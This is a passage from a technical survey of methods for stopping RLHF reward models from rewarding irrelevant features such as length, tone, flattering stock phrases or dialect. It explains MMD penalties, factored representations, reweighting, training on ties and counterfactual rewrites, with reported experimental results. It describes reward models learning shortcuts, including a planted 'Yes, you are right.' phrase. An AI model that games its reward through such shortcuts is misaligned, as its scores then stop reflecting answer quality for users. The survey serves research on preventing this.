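where p and p′ come from P, and q and q′ from Q.

Suppose two short answers score 0 and 1, two long answers score 1 and 2, and the similarity of two scores is k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2). The average similarity is 0.803 within each set (counting each score's similarity to itself) and 0.587 between the sets, so MMD² = 0.803 + 0.803 − 2 × 0.587 = 0.432. If the long answers also scored 0 and 1, MMD² would be zero. The MMD also detects differences between sets with the same average. If the short answers score 0 and 2 and the long ones both score 1, MMD² is 0.35.

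For a nuisance variable and a label that each have two values, Veitch and colleagues define two penalties:

marginal = MMD(P(f(X) | Z = 0), P(f(X) | Z = 1))

conditional = MMD(P(f(X) | Z = 0, Y = 0), P(f(X) | Z = 1, Y = 0)) + MMD(P(f(X) | Z = 0, Y = 1), P(f(X) | Z = 1, Y = 1))

Training then minimises the ordinary loss plus λ times either the marginal or the conditional penalty. The marginal penalty pushes a model towards demographic parity and suits data in which the text came before the label. The conditional penalty pushes it towards equalized odds. It suits data in which the label came before the text, and data selected on both the label and the nuisance variable.

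The program calculates the penalty separately for each small batch of training data. Veitch and colleagues used batches of 1,024 texts. Length has too many values for a batch to contain enough answers at each one, so Wang and colleagues sort answers into bins by length and add up the MMD for every pair of bins. They tried 10, 20 and 30 bins, which give 45, 190 and 435 pairs. Their batches held 128 comparisons, or 256 answers, so 30 bins would average eight or nine answers each, making the MMD estimates noisy. Wider bins reduce the noise, but the penalty ignores differences in length within a bin.

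### Matching the penalty to the data

Veitch and colleagues tested whether a penalty on whole distributions changes how a model treats individual texts. They needed texts with exact counterparts, so they took Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery and randomly assigned each one a suffix, changing "the" to either "thexxxxx" or "theyyyyy". Swapping the suffix in a review produces its perfect counterfactual. They then selected reviews so that 70% of those with one suffix were favourable, compared with 30% of those with the other, and trained BERT, a language model from Google, to predict whether a review was favourable.

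A reviewer has an opinion before writing the review, so the conditional penalty matches these data. Swapping the suffixes changed the predicted label for 1.4% of reviews with the conditional penalty, compared with 2.8% at best with the marginal penalty. Strong marginal penalties also reduced accuracy. The selection made favourable reviews much more common with one suffix, so even a perfect classifier would violate demographic parity.

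Because "thexxxxx" is artificial, Veitch and colleagues also used a natural nuisance variable, the sentiment of a review, measured by its star rating. One model predicted whether readers would vote a review helpful, a task in which the text comes before the label. Another predicted whether the product had the tag "Clothing", where the label comes before the text. The researchers made approximate pairs by replacing positive adjectives with random negative ones, and vice versa. The matching penalty made predictions less sensitive to these changes in both tasks, but the marginal penalty made them more sensitive in the clothing task.

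The matching penalty also helped when the correlation between sentiment and label changed. In the training data, the two agreed for 30% of reviews. As the researchers raised this share in the test data, the accuracy of ordinary models fell steeply, and at 80% the ordinary helpfulness model did worse than guessing. The accuracy of models with the matching penalty changed much less, though it was somewhat lower on data resembling their training data.

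Another test used pairs of sentences that workers had written to contradict each other, follow from each other or do neither. Contradictions in this collection often contain words such as "not", which a model can use as a shortcut. The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the combination of label and negation that the model handled worst, while the marginal penalty did not. But when λ was too large, the model gave every pair the same answer, which always makes the penalty zero.

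### Four tests of a causal reward model

Wang and colleagues call a reward model with an MMD penalty a causal reward model. In each experiment, they trained one from Llama-3 8B, an open language model from Meta, and used its scores to train another copy of Llama by reinforcement learning. They derived only the marginal penalty from their causal diagram, but they also tried a conditional version, which applies the penalty separately to the chosen and the rejected answers.

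The flattery test used the dataset in which "Yes, you are right." begins 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. After training, the researchers generated 50 answers to each test prompt. All 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.67% of prompts with an ordinary reward model, 62.64% with the marginal penalty and 19.78% with the conditional penalty.

The change may have been smaller than it looks from these figures. If a model used the phrase equally often on every prompt, 92.67% would mean that 99.8% of its answers contained it, and 19.78% would mean that 96.8% did. The frequency probably varied between prompts, so the conditional penalty may have removed the phrase from many more answers than this, but we can't tell from the count how many.

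The test also provides little evidence about flattery in the usual sense, because the user was right in every prompt and "Yes, you are right." was therefore true. It measures reliance on that phrase, not whether the resulting language model would agree with a user who was wrong.

To test the effect on length bias, Wang and colleagues compared 60 language models trained with penalised reward models with 56 trained with ordinary ones, some of which had a direct length penalty subtracted from their reward. They varied the settings in both groups and judged every model by how often its answers beat those of the model it started from. Both versions of the MMD penalty generally did better than the direct length penalty. The researchers also had reward models rank 50 answers to each prompt. The top-ranked answers were shorter with a larger λ, so the bias towards length had weakened, but full independence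 would require the average length to be the same at every rank.

The third test concerned concepts that happen to accompany a favourable opinion. Wang and colleagues filtered restaurant, film and shoe reviews so that all the positive ones mentioned a particular concept, such as food, and trained models to answer "positive" or "negative". The bias score measures how much a model leans towards one answer when the concept appears, so 0 is best. The table shows the size of the bias regardless of direction, averaged over three concepts for each kind of review.

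| Reviews | Reward model | Accuracy when the concept appears | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | Ordinary | 70.1% | 13.9 |
| | Marginal penalty | 97.7% | 3.8 |
| | Conditional penalty | 98.6% | 0.6 |
| Films | Ordinary | 73.9% | 18.2 |
| | Marginal penalty | 88.0% | 11.7 |
| | Conditional penalty | 57.6% | 6.2 |
| Shoes | Ordinary | 67.0% | 9.9 |
| | Marginal penalty | 65.3% | 2.3 |
| | Conditional penalty | 82.4% | 1.8 |

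Both penalties worked very well on restaurant reviews. On film reviews, the conditional penalty lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points and left the model not much better than guessing. The model's low bias is weak evidence of success, since a model that guesses also has no bias. Wang and colleagues leave this trade-off to future work. The loss of accuracy may have come from too strong a penalty, because they set λ to 0.3 for the conditional version on film reviews and to 0.1 on the other two collections.

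The last test was for discrimination. Wang and colleagues filtered a public collection of preference labels down to the 35,567 examples that contained words for age, gender or race, and sorted these into 60 bins. They gave the trained language models decisions about people, such as whether a patient should have priority for a kidney transplant, and estimated how strongly each characteristic affected the decision. When gender and race could be inferred only from a name, the average effect was 0.224 with the ordinary reward model, 0.158 with the conditional penalty and 0.107 with the marginal one. When the prompt stated the characteristics outright, the effect was tiny even with the ordinary model, at 0.018, and was 0.009 with the other two. The general quality of the answers hardly changed in comparisons judged by GPT-4o.

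One result within these averages got worse. With names only, the effect of gender rose from 0.181 to 0.264 under the conditional penalty. The bins were also crude. The word lists count "sophisticated" as a sign of middle age and "gay" as a gender, so the penalty partly equalised something other than the nuisance variable the researchers had in mind.

### Why the conditional version often did better

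The conditional penalty gave the best result on the planted phrase and on two of the three review collections, although Wang and colleagues' theory supports only the marginal penalty. The way they built the data may explain the result for the planted phrase. In 100 pairs of answers, about 80 preferred and 20 rejected answers contain the phrase. A reward model that ignores the phrase and always scores the better answer higher therefore gives a high score to about 80 of the 100 answers with the phrase and to only 20 of the 100 without it. The marginal penalty penalises this difference even though the model's scores are correct. The conditional penalty does not, because it compares scores only within the preferred answers and within the rejected answers, and the researchers added the phrase at random within each group.

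Wang and colleagues already knew which answer was preferred when they decided where to put the phrase. The label in effect came first, so by Veitch and colleagues' rule the conditional penalty is the correct one for this dataset. The discrimination test used ordinary preference labels, which people gave to finished answers, and there the marginal penalty did better overall. This also fits the rule, though the difference between two trained models could easily be due to chance.

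The concept test is harder to explain. Each review appears twice in the training data, once with the right answer and once with the wrong one. A perfect reward model gives every review one high score and one low score, so it satisfies both signatures. But if each concept always accompanied the same opinion, a model that scored answers from the concept alone would satisfy them too. There is no theoretical reason to prefer either penalty here, and the theory doesn't fully explain why the penalties helped as much as they did.

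The conditional penalty is not better in general. A model can satisfy equalized odds by copying biased labels, so if annotators themselves prefer long answers, only the marginal penalty counteracts that preference.

### Splitting the internal representation

An MMD penalty requires someone to name the nuisance variable and measure it for every item. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this requirement in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. Their method, CausalRM, converts the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a prompt and its answer into two shorter lists. A list of 128 numbers is meant to hold what matters for quality, and a list of 512 is meant to hold everything else. The reward is a weighted sum of the 128 numbers, so it can't use the other list directly.

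Three additions to the loss encourage a sensible division:

- An extra predictor tries to guess the annotators' choice from the 512 numbers, while training adjusts the lists to make it fail.
- A decoder has to reconstruct the original representation from both lists, so that little information disappears.
- A further penalty limits how much information each list can carry.

Yang and colleagues compared CausalRM with their own implementation of the MMD penalty. One test used mathematical problems, and another used conversations. In the training data for the conversations, they added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, 30% of each kind began with the phrase. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the right answer. "New" means that the test data came from different collections than the training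 data.

| Reward model | Maths | Maths, new | Planted phrase | Planted phrase, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 83.0% | 59.2% | 53.9% |
| MMD penalty | 69.3% | 83.6% | 67.1% | 57.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 85.6% | 70.6% | 61.2% |

CausalRM's scores also varied less with length. Yang and colleagues grouped correct mathematical solutions by length and calculated the standard deviation of the groups' average rewards. It was 0.03 for CausalRM and 0.09 for the MMD penalty, even though the MMD penalty explicitly targets length. The ordinary reward model gave long solutions lower rewards here, so a length bias doesn't always favour the longer answer.

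A reward model could also produce a flat line by ignoring its input entirely. To rule this out, the researchers took 700 correct solutions and made only the final answer wrong. CausalRM's reward fell in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for the ordinary model.

It isn't clear why the method works. Nothing in the training identifies the planted phrase as irrelevant. Because the phrase helps predict the annotators' choice, the extra predictor should remove it from the 512 numbers. The decoder, which requires complete information, should then push it into the 128 that determine the reward, making the reward depend more on the phrase. Yet removing the extra predictor lowered accuracy on the planted phrase from 70.6% to 67.3%. Yang and colleagues prove that the relevant information is recoverable, but their proof assumes data from several settings that differ only in their irrelevant features,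 and the training procedure does not use such settings.

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, also split the representation in two, but they specify the nuisance variable. Their method, CARD, trains an encoder that turns each text into two lists of numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the text from them. A penalty makes one list statistically independent of a measured nuisance variable, such as the presence of a phrase. A reward model then learns from that list alone. Ng and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, this list keeps all the hidden factors that are independent of the nuisance variable and none of the others, as long as the nuisance variable affects the others strongly enough.

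Their flattery test is better designed than Wang and colleagues' because some users suggest a wrong answer. In the training data, "Yes, you are right." begins 80% of the preferred answers to users who are right and 20% of the rejected answers to users who are wrong. The researchers varied these shares across eight test sets and recorded each model's worst accuracy. They ran a similar test on shoe reviews, where positive reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size.

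| Reward model | Worst accuracy, flattery | Worst accuracy, concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 31% |
| MMD penalty | 54% | 34% |
| CARD | 63% | 60% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

CARD was clearly the most robust, but its 60% is only a modest improvement on the 49% that random scores get. All these models used BERT, which is small and old, so larger models might do better. On concepts, the MMD penalty improved the worst accuracy by only 3 points, far less than Wang and colleagues' results on restaurant reviews suggest.

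Ng and colleagues also prove that, even when the nuisance variables are unnamed, the factors that several annotators all share can be recovered if each annotator responds to different irrelevant features. The proof assumes, among other things, that rewards are weighted sums of the factors. An irrelevant feature that sways every annotator would be indistinguishable from a relevant one.

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, start from a different idea. They treat lengthening an answer or changing its tone as an operation, and define a similarity between answers that stays the same whichever operations someone applies to them. Mathematicians call this a group-invariant kernel. It is impractical to calculate exactly, so their method, PRISM, measures a few features of each answer and compares those. The loss for one comparison is

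−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − λ₁K) + λ₂ Σ corr(r, feature)².

K is close to 1 if the two answers have similar features and close to 0 if they differ greatly. Training therefore pushes the rewards slightly further apart when the answers are alike in length and tone, since only quality can then separate them. The effect is small because Ye and colleagues never set λ₁ above 0.1. When two answers have equal rewards, the correction is proportional to at most 0.525 instead of 0.5. The second term probably matters more. It penalises any correlation within a batch between rewards and features but, unlike the MMD, detects only linear relationships.

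With PRISM, the reward's correlations with length, tone and flattery were close to zero. The model scored 87.8% on RewardBench, a common test of reward models, compared with 87.0% for the best of the other methods. On RM-Bench, which includes misleading differences in style, it averaged 71.0%, compared with 70.1% for the best competitor. But on the hardest comparisons in RM-Bench, it was right only 46.9% of the time, while another model was right 53.0% of the time. The competitors were trained on different data, so these small gaps can't confidently be credited to the method.

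PRISM's list of features is also strange. It includes length and vocabulary variety, which the program counts, and flattery, creativity and helpfulness, which GPT-4o rates from 0 to 10. Most people who buy preference labels want the reward model to give helpful answers a higher reward, so penalising the correlation between reward and helpfulness works against the model's purpose.

### Keeping useful information about the nuisance

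Full invariance can discard useful information, as with the word "betrayed", and the same is true of length. If someone asks for a proof in five steps, a ten-word answer is too short, but a reward model that is fully invariant to length can't penalise it for that. CARD has the same drawback, because it discards every hidden factor that is statistically dependent on the nuisance variable.

In 2021, Puli and colleagues proposed a less drastic remedy called nuisance-randomised distillation. It removes the correlation between the nuisance variable and the label from the data, then lets the model use whatever still predicts the label reliably.

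The simplest way to remove the correlation is to count some items more than others. Each item gets the weight p(y)/p(y | z), the overall frequency of its label divided by the frequency of that label among items with the same nuisance value. Suppose Kevin, the injured friend, and Tom each tell 100 stories about broken promises. Annotators label 80 of Kevin's stories and 40 of Tom's "wrong", so 60% are "wrong" overall.

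| Narrator and label | Stories | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin, "wrong" | 80 | 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 | 60 |
| Kevin, "not wrong" | 20 | 0.4 / 0.2 = 2 | 40 |
| Tom, "wrong" | 40 | 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 | 60 |
| Tom, "not wrong" | 60 | 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67 | 40 |

After weighting, the narrator alone no longer predicts the verdict. Puli and colleagues also describe a version that trains a generative model to produce new items in which the label and the nuisance variable are unrelated.

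The distillation step then looks for the summary of each text that best predicts the label in the reweighted data, subject to one condition. Once the summary is known, the nuisance variable must add no information about the label. The summary can still contain information about the nuisance variable. If the text fully reveals the nuisance variable, knowing it separately adds nothing, so the model may use the whole text.

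A model that uses only the word "betrayed", which appeared only when the friend told of a broken promise, fails this condition. If the pronouns show who is speaking, a model that uses both the word and the pronouns passes. When the friend narrates, the presence or absence of "betrayed" tells the model whether a promise was broken, and when Tom narrates, the model predicts 50%. A fully invariant model would have to predict 50% for every story.

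The gain comes with unequal treatment of the two narrators. The friend's account of a broken promise gets a prediction of 100%, and Tom's account of the same event gets 50%. This is reasonable if the developer's only worry is that the correlation between narrator and label will differ elsewhere, but unacceptable if the developer considers the narrator a nuisance because both accounts deserve the same verdict.

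The method can also give a few examples very large weights. If only 2% of Kevin's stories were labelled "not wrong" and the overall share were 40%, each of those stories would get a weight of 20, and one careless annotation could noticeably change the model. Puli and colleagues also assume that a given label and nuisance value produce the same kinds of text everywhere, which is more plausible when the label is set before the text is written than when people label finished texts. Their tests used images, including chest X-rays where the nuisance variable was the parts of the picture outside the lungs.

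Above all, reweighting relies on the labels being correct. In the earlier example, biased annotators labelled 20 of 100 other tweets "offensive" and 40 of 100 AAE tweets, half of those 40 only because of the dialect. Giving the tweets labelled "offensive" a weight of 0.75 if they are in AAE and 1.5 if they are not, and reweighting the rest to match, would make the share 30% in both groups, but half of the AAE tweets with that label would still be inoffensive. Fixing these mistakes requires changing the labels. Similarly, if annotators favour the longer of two equally accurate answers, the label would have to be changed to a tie.

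## Adding ties and rewritten answers to preference data

Annotators usually have to name a winner even when two answers are equally good. Thornley and colleagues have the impression that some companies let annotators declare ties but leave the tied pairs out of the training data. They argue these pairs are worth keeping. If two equally good answers differ only in irrelevant features, a model can learn to score them alike only by relying less on those features.

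### Training on a tie

The Bradley-Terry loss needs a winner, so a developer either picks the winner of each tie at random or enters the tie twice, once with each answer as the winner. If m is the difference between the two scores, the average loss is

−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)].

The loss on a tie is lowest when the two answers' scores differ by m = 0, where it is about 0.69, and it rises to 1.13 at m = 2. Training on ties therefore resembles logit pairing, which also penalises a difference between two outputs. But ties enter the data as ordinary comparisons, so the loss function stays the same.

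Suppose a reward model scores the longer of two equally accurate answers 0.85 higher, which means that it gives the longer answer a 70% chance of winning. If the longer answer happens to be the random winner, training raises the weight on length in proportion to 0.3. If the shorter answer is the winner, training lowers the weight in proportion to 0.7. On average, the weight falls in proportion to half the difference, or 0.2. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues give the general formula for this average gradient:

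(β/2) tanh(m/2) d.

Here d is the difference between the two answers in their irrelevant features, and β is a constant that, in DPO, limits how far training moves a model from its starting point. If β = 1 and the answers differ by one unit of length, the formula gives ½ × tanh(0.425) = 0.2. With a step size of 0.5, training on the tie lowers the weight on length from 0.85 to 0.75, and a second step lowers it to 0.66. The steps shrink with the difference in scores and stop when it reaches zero. The weight on accuracy does not change, because the two answers are equally accurate.

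The ordinary comparisons in the dataset, however many there are, keep pushing the weight on length up, because chosen answers may be longer on average and differences in length may correlate with differences in quality. Ties add to neither effect, because their random labels make the average difference in length between chosen and rejected answers zero, and the two answers in a tie are equal in quality. Ties only add pairs in which length varies without predicting which answer is chosen.

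How much this helps depends on how many ties there are and how strongly their members differ. Let α be the share of ordinary comparisons in the training data, v the average squared difference in length within them, and t the same average for the ties. For a single nuisance variable, the analysis in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* by Moya and colleagues implies that the weight on length falls to at most

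αv / (αv + (1 − α)t)

of its former size. If 30% of the pairs are ties and t is five times v, this is 0.7 / (0.7 + 1.5), or about a third. The weight would reach zero only if every pair were a tie, but then the data would contain no evidence that accuracy is good.

The formula assumes that the model adds up fixed features and that its score differences are small. Moya and colleagues also tested a small neural network, which doesn't meet these assumptions. When they reversed the correlation between relevant and irrelevant features, the network chose correctly only about 25% of the time. Thornley and colleagues report that accuracy did not improve as the training data grew from 2,000 to 128,000 comparisons. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70%.

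In the test with invented hotels, ordinary training gave 74% accuracy without the correlation and 64% with the correlation reversed. Adding ties between hotels with very different irrelevant features raised these figures to 83% and 87%. Ties between hotels with similar irrelevant features raised them to 82% and 77%, so the improvement on reversed data depended on the kind of tie and not just on having more data. Oddly, the model trained with the first kind of tie did better with the correlation reversed than without it, though a model that merely relied less on the irrelevant features should do worse on reversed data.

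A developer could instead collect comparisons in which the better answer is the shorter one. Thornley and colleagues call these aimed preferences, and each one reduces the weight on length more than a tie does. But aimed preferences require the developer to name and measure the feature, and too many of them would make the model prefer short answers. Ties have neither problem. They reduce the weight on any irrelevant feature that differs between the tied answers, including features nobody has thought of.

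### Choosing which ties to use

A tie has no effect if the model already scores its two members alike, because tanh(0) = 0. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues therefore work out which ties a developer should choose from a large pool. They measure a model's reliance on irrelevant features as E, the average square of the part of the score difference that comes from those features. Adding tie j with a small weight then lowers E in proportion to

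A_j = (β/2N) tanh(m_j/2) ⟨∇E, K⁻¹d_j⟩,

where N is the number of ordinary comparisons. The angle brackets multiply two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up the results. ∇E is the direction in which reliance grows fastest, and K measures how strongly the ordinary comparisons resist a change in the weights on irrelevant features. The effects of several ties add up as long as their total weight is small, so the best set of 100 ties consists of the 100 with the largest A_j.

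Training on some ties increases E. Suppose a model gives length a weight of 2 and bullet points a weight of 1, and a tie pairs a long answer without bullet points with a shorter answer that has them. The model scores the long answer higher, so training on the tie lowers the weight on length, say to 1.9, and raises the weight on bullet points to 1.1. If the average squared difference in the ordinary comparisons is 1 for length and 4 for bullet points, and the two differences are unrelated, E rises from 2² + 4 × 1² = 8 to 1.9² + 4 × 1.1² = 8.45.

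Calculating A_j for a language model takes a lot of compute and requires a way to measure the model's reliance on the irrelevant features. Moya and colleagues propose choosing the ties whose answers the model scores most differently, which takes less compute. They prove that this is the best rule based on scores alone if the differences between tied answers follow a bell curve with the same pattern as the ordinary comparisons. The expected benefit of a tie is then proportional to m × tanh(m/2), where m is the difference in scores, so a tie with a score difference of 2 has about 76 times the expected benefit of one with a difference of 0.2.

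They tested both rules against choosing ties at random. With the simplest models, 100 ties chosen by score difference gave the same accuracy as about 300 random ones when the correlations were reversed. They then trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, on 5,000 comparisons and up to 2,000 ties. On a new version of the hotel task, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. With 500 ties each, accuracy was 92.1% for the selected ties and 74.6% for the random ones. In another task, the better answer was always the safe one, which also usually contained more blue diamond emojis. Each tie paired a safe answer with the same answer without emojis. On this task, 500 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. The rule that takes less computation did about as well as the other on hotels and better on emojis.

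Selecting the ties with the largest score differences saves training time, but all 2,000 ties must still be made before they can be ranked. Selection may also be risky outside such experiments. Moya and colleagues knew that their tied answers were equally good because a program had changed only the irrelevant details. If annotators declare the ties, some pairs will really differ in quality, and a good model will give those pairs large score differences, so selection would favour the annotators' mistakes.

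The best time to add ties depended on how many there were. Moya and colleagues either trained a new model on the ordinary hotel comparisons and the ties together, or gave the ties to a model already trained on the ordinary comparisons. With 100 selected ties, the already trained model was more accurate when correlations were reversed (67.3% compared with 55.9%). With all 2,000 ties, the new model was more accurate (95.3% compared with 80.2%). The already trained model had still improved from 30.5%, but its average squared score difference between tied hotels rose from 27.4 to about 32.8, compared with 0.48 for the new model. A model can therefore become more accurate on new data without getting closer to counterfactual invariance.

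### Who judges that two answers are equally good

A commenter on the post by Thornley and colleagues objected that nobody can observe whether an answer is good, only whether it looks good to a judge. A careful judge makes fewer mistakes than a hurried one but tends to make them in the same direction. Thornley and colleagues accept this and reply that ties declared by a careful judge can stop a model from relying on features that fool only hurried judges, but cannot make the model better than that judge.

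Suppose annotators value a compliment as much as half a point of accuracy. They will declare a tie if one answer has a compliment and the other has none but is half a point more accurate. A model that gives both answers the same score must also value a compliment at half a point. So if a model overvalues compliments more than its annotators do, training on ties will only bring it down to their level. This training mainly corrects the model's own error, and it corrects the annotators' error only when the ties come from a better source than the other labels.

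Thornley and colleagues suggest that a language model could produce ties by changing an answer in many ways without changing its quality. Annotators would then check the result. Other researchers have looked for ties that don't need this check.

### Answers borrowed from other prompts

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) creates ties by pairing two answers taken from other prompts. If the prompt asks about the causes of a war and the answers are about baking bread and repairing a bicycle, neither is useful, so the pair is labelled a tie. A reward model that still prefers one must be responding to something that doesn't depend on the prompt, such as length, bold type or an opening phrase.

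For each original comparison, their program adds two pairs of answers taken from other prompts, which makes six answers and 15 possible pairs. One of these is the original comparison and keeps its label. In eight pairs, only one answer belongs to the original prompt, and the program labels it the winner. The other six pairs contain only answers from other prompts, and the program labels them ties.

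Suppose the longer answer won 80% of the original comparisons. In the eight pairs with one borrowed answer, the longer answer should win about half the time, because any answer to the prompt, good or bad, beats any answer to another prompt. Across all nine pairs with a winner, the rule "pick the longer answer" would be right only about 53% of the time.

With this extra data, a reward model based on Google's Gemma-2-9B improved from 80.6% to 84.2% on RewardBench. The researchers then used each reward model to train a language model. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares answers while adjusting for their length, the language model trained with the new reward model had a win rate of 52.5%, compared with 33.5% for the one trained with the ordinary reward model.

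The method needs no list of irrelevant features, but it treats everything that doesn't depend on the prompt as irrelevant, which is too broad. A bread recipe and instructions for making a weapon are equally useless as answers about the causes of a war, but they are not equally harmless. In later tests of RRM by other researchers, accuracy on safety questions fell from 77.5% to 74.7% for one reward model but rose for others, so the labels do not seem to lower it consistently. Moya and colleagues point out that their own theory does not cover these ties, because it requires the two answers to have identical relevant features, and answers to different prompts generally have different content.

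### Naming the relevant features instead

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* describes Crome, a method from Google DeepMind that combines borrowed answers with rewritten ones. It has five steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, names the qualities that should count, such as factual accuracy and relevance.
2. For each comparison, Gemini rewrites the better answer to make it worse in one of these qualities, or the worse answer to make it better. The higher-quality version is the winner of the new pair.
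3. The program attaches pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, to an unrelated question and labels them ties.
4. An ordinary reward model scores the new pairs, and the program keeps those that this model gets wrong or is unsure about.
5. A new reward model trains on the original comparisons, the rewritten pairs and the ties. The loss is the usual one, with the tie loss described earlier for the ties.

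The rewritten pairs are meant to teach a reward model to prefer qualities such as clarity, while the ties are meant to teach it to ignore features such as length. If Gemini makes an answer clearer by adding two sentences, the clearer version wins but is also longer, so the pair alone could teach the model to prefer length. When the program attaches the same pair to an unrelated question, clarity no longer helps and the label is a tie. A model that rewards length regardless of the question will get this tie wrong.

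The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for reward models that read both answers together and pick one.

| Language model used | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.2% | 82.0% | 83.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.8% | 66.2% | 70.7% |

Most of Crome's advantage came from questions about safety and reasoning. With Gemma-2-9B, it was right on 87.1% of the safety questions, compared with 74.7% for RRM. On difficult conversations, it did slightly better than RRM with Gemma-2-9B and slightly worse with Qwen. Another test checked whether reward models still pick the right answer after a change that should not matter, such as a paraphrase or some irrelevant code. Crome did better than the other methods on 21 of 23 kinds of change, although its training data included none of them.

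Reward models can also choose the best of several answers. When each reward model chose from 32 answers to the same prompt, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice 45% of the time and RRM's 22% of the time, and called the rest ties. With four answers, the figures were 28% and 14%. An unusual irrelevant feature is more likely to appear among 32 answers than among four, so Crome's larger lead with 32 is some evidence that it resists irrelevant features that nobody planned for.

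The researchers tried other ways of making ties. In one, Gemini changed the worse answer's content to match the better one's but kept its style. In another, it paraphrased an answer. Adding any kind of tie gave better results than using rewritten pairs alone. Ties made with unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench, while matching the content gave the best results on the test with paraphrases and other harmless changes. However, paraphrasing can accidentally change the content as well as the wording.

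Some of Crome's success may come from the information Gemini adds to the data rather than from ignoring irrelevant features. Each rewritten pair reflects Gemini's assessment of what makes an answer more accurate or relevant, which ordinary training lacks. When the researchers replaced Gemini with a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, they still found an improvement and concluded that the method does not depend on a strong language model. But Crome's advantage over RRM on RewardBench fell from 5.3 percentage points to 2.6, so the choice of language model seems to matter a good deal.

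Crome needs a list of the features that are relevant to an answer's quality, although the paper says that it needs no knowledge of the irrelevant ones. The paper's causal model assumes that the true quality of an answer depends only on the listed features, so anything missing from the list is treated as irrelevant. If the list for a reply to a grieving person includes accuracy, relevance and clarity but not kindness, Crome will not deliberately produce pairs that differ in kindness. The reward model can then learn the value of kindness only from the original comparisons, whose labels Crome is meant to improve on. The same would happen to Tom's obligations to a brother if a list of moral considerations included promises and harm but left out family.

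Listing the relevant features may still be easier than listing the irrelevant ones, because there are probably fewer relevant ones. A theorem in the paper supports this by showing that, in a simplified model, the number of rewritten answers needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features. However, the theorem assumes that rewrites are perfect and that changing a relevant feature never changes an irrelevant one. The answer that became longer when Gemini made it clearer violates the second assumption, and the paper gives such cases as a reason for adding ties.

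### Giving some comparisons less weight

Edited answers can also be used to test the training data instead of adding to it. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules to change the formatting, wordiness, tone or stock phrases of the chosen answer in each comparison. During training, it measures how much these edits change the model's preference, and gives less weight to comparisons where the preference depends heavily on such details.

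The program calculates a sensitivity s for each comparison. This is the average change in the score difference across edits, plus a penalty multiplied by the fraction of edits that make the model prefer the rejected answer. The comparison's weight in the loss is 1 − s, with a minimum of 0.1. Suppose the model scores the chosen answer 0.6 above the rejected one, and this difference falls to 0.4 with one edit and −0.1 with the other. The average change is (0.2 + 0.7)/2 = 0.45. One of the two edits reversed the preference, so a penalty of 0.2 adds 0.1. This makes s 0.55 and the weight 0.45.

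Adding ties and rewritten answers to the preference data raised the accuracy of a reward model based on Qwen3-4B from 69.0% to 73.1% on RM-Bench. On the hardest comparisons, where the worse answer has the more attractive style, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0%, which is no better than guessing. A larger model improved from 49.8% to 54.4% on those comparisons.

The program has to keep recalculating the weights during training. When Liu and colleagues calculated them only once, before training, overall accuracy fell to 66.4%, below that of ordinary training. An untrained reward model has not yet learned any shortcuts, so the changes in its scores after the edits do not show which comparisons will later lead it to learn a shortcut.

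A lower weight only makes the model learn less from the comparison, including what it could have learned about quality, whereas a tie would train it to treat the edits as irrelevant. On the other hand, a bad edit does less damage with this method, because the method never treats an edited answer as equal to the original. The edit may distort one weight, but it doesn't add a false label as a bad tie would.

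### Rewriting twice

Ties made by rewriting, Crome's rewritten pairs and DynaCF's edits all depend on the changed answer differing from the original only in the intended way. But a language model asked to change one thing usually makes other changes too, such as correcting spelling, tidying the formatting or smoothing the style.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found a way to cancel much of this effect when measuring how a reward model responds to a feature. They took film reviews and added typos only to those that began with a vowel. A reward model should give lower scores to reviews with typos, but the first letter shouldn't affect the score. They then asked GPT-4o to rewrite each review so that it began with a consonant if it had begun with a vowel, and vice versa.

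One review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". GPT-4o changed the beginning to "Great to see some", but it also corrected the typos. The reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing the original with the rewrite would suggest that beginning with a vowel lowers a review's reward by 2 points. Reber and colleagues instead had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to begin with a vowel again. The result, "It was great to see some", also scored −5.6. Neither rewrite has typos, so comparing them gives the correct effect of zero.

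In general, let R be the reward and Re(y, w) the result of rewriting answer y so that it has the feature (w = 1) or lacks it (w = 0). For an answer that has the feature, the estimated effect is

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)),

and for an answer that lacks it,

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

The estimator, called RATE, is the average of these differences over all answers. Reber and colleagues prove that it is correct on average under two assumptions. The first is that the accidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. For example, GPT-4o must be equally likely to correct typos when adding an initial vowel and when removing one. The second is that the accidental changes add the same amount to the reward regardless of the rest of the answer.

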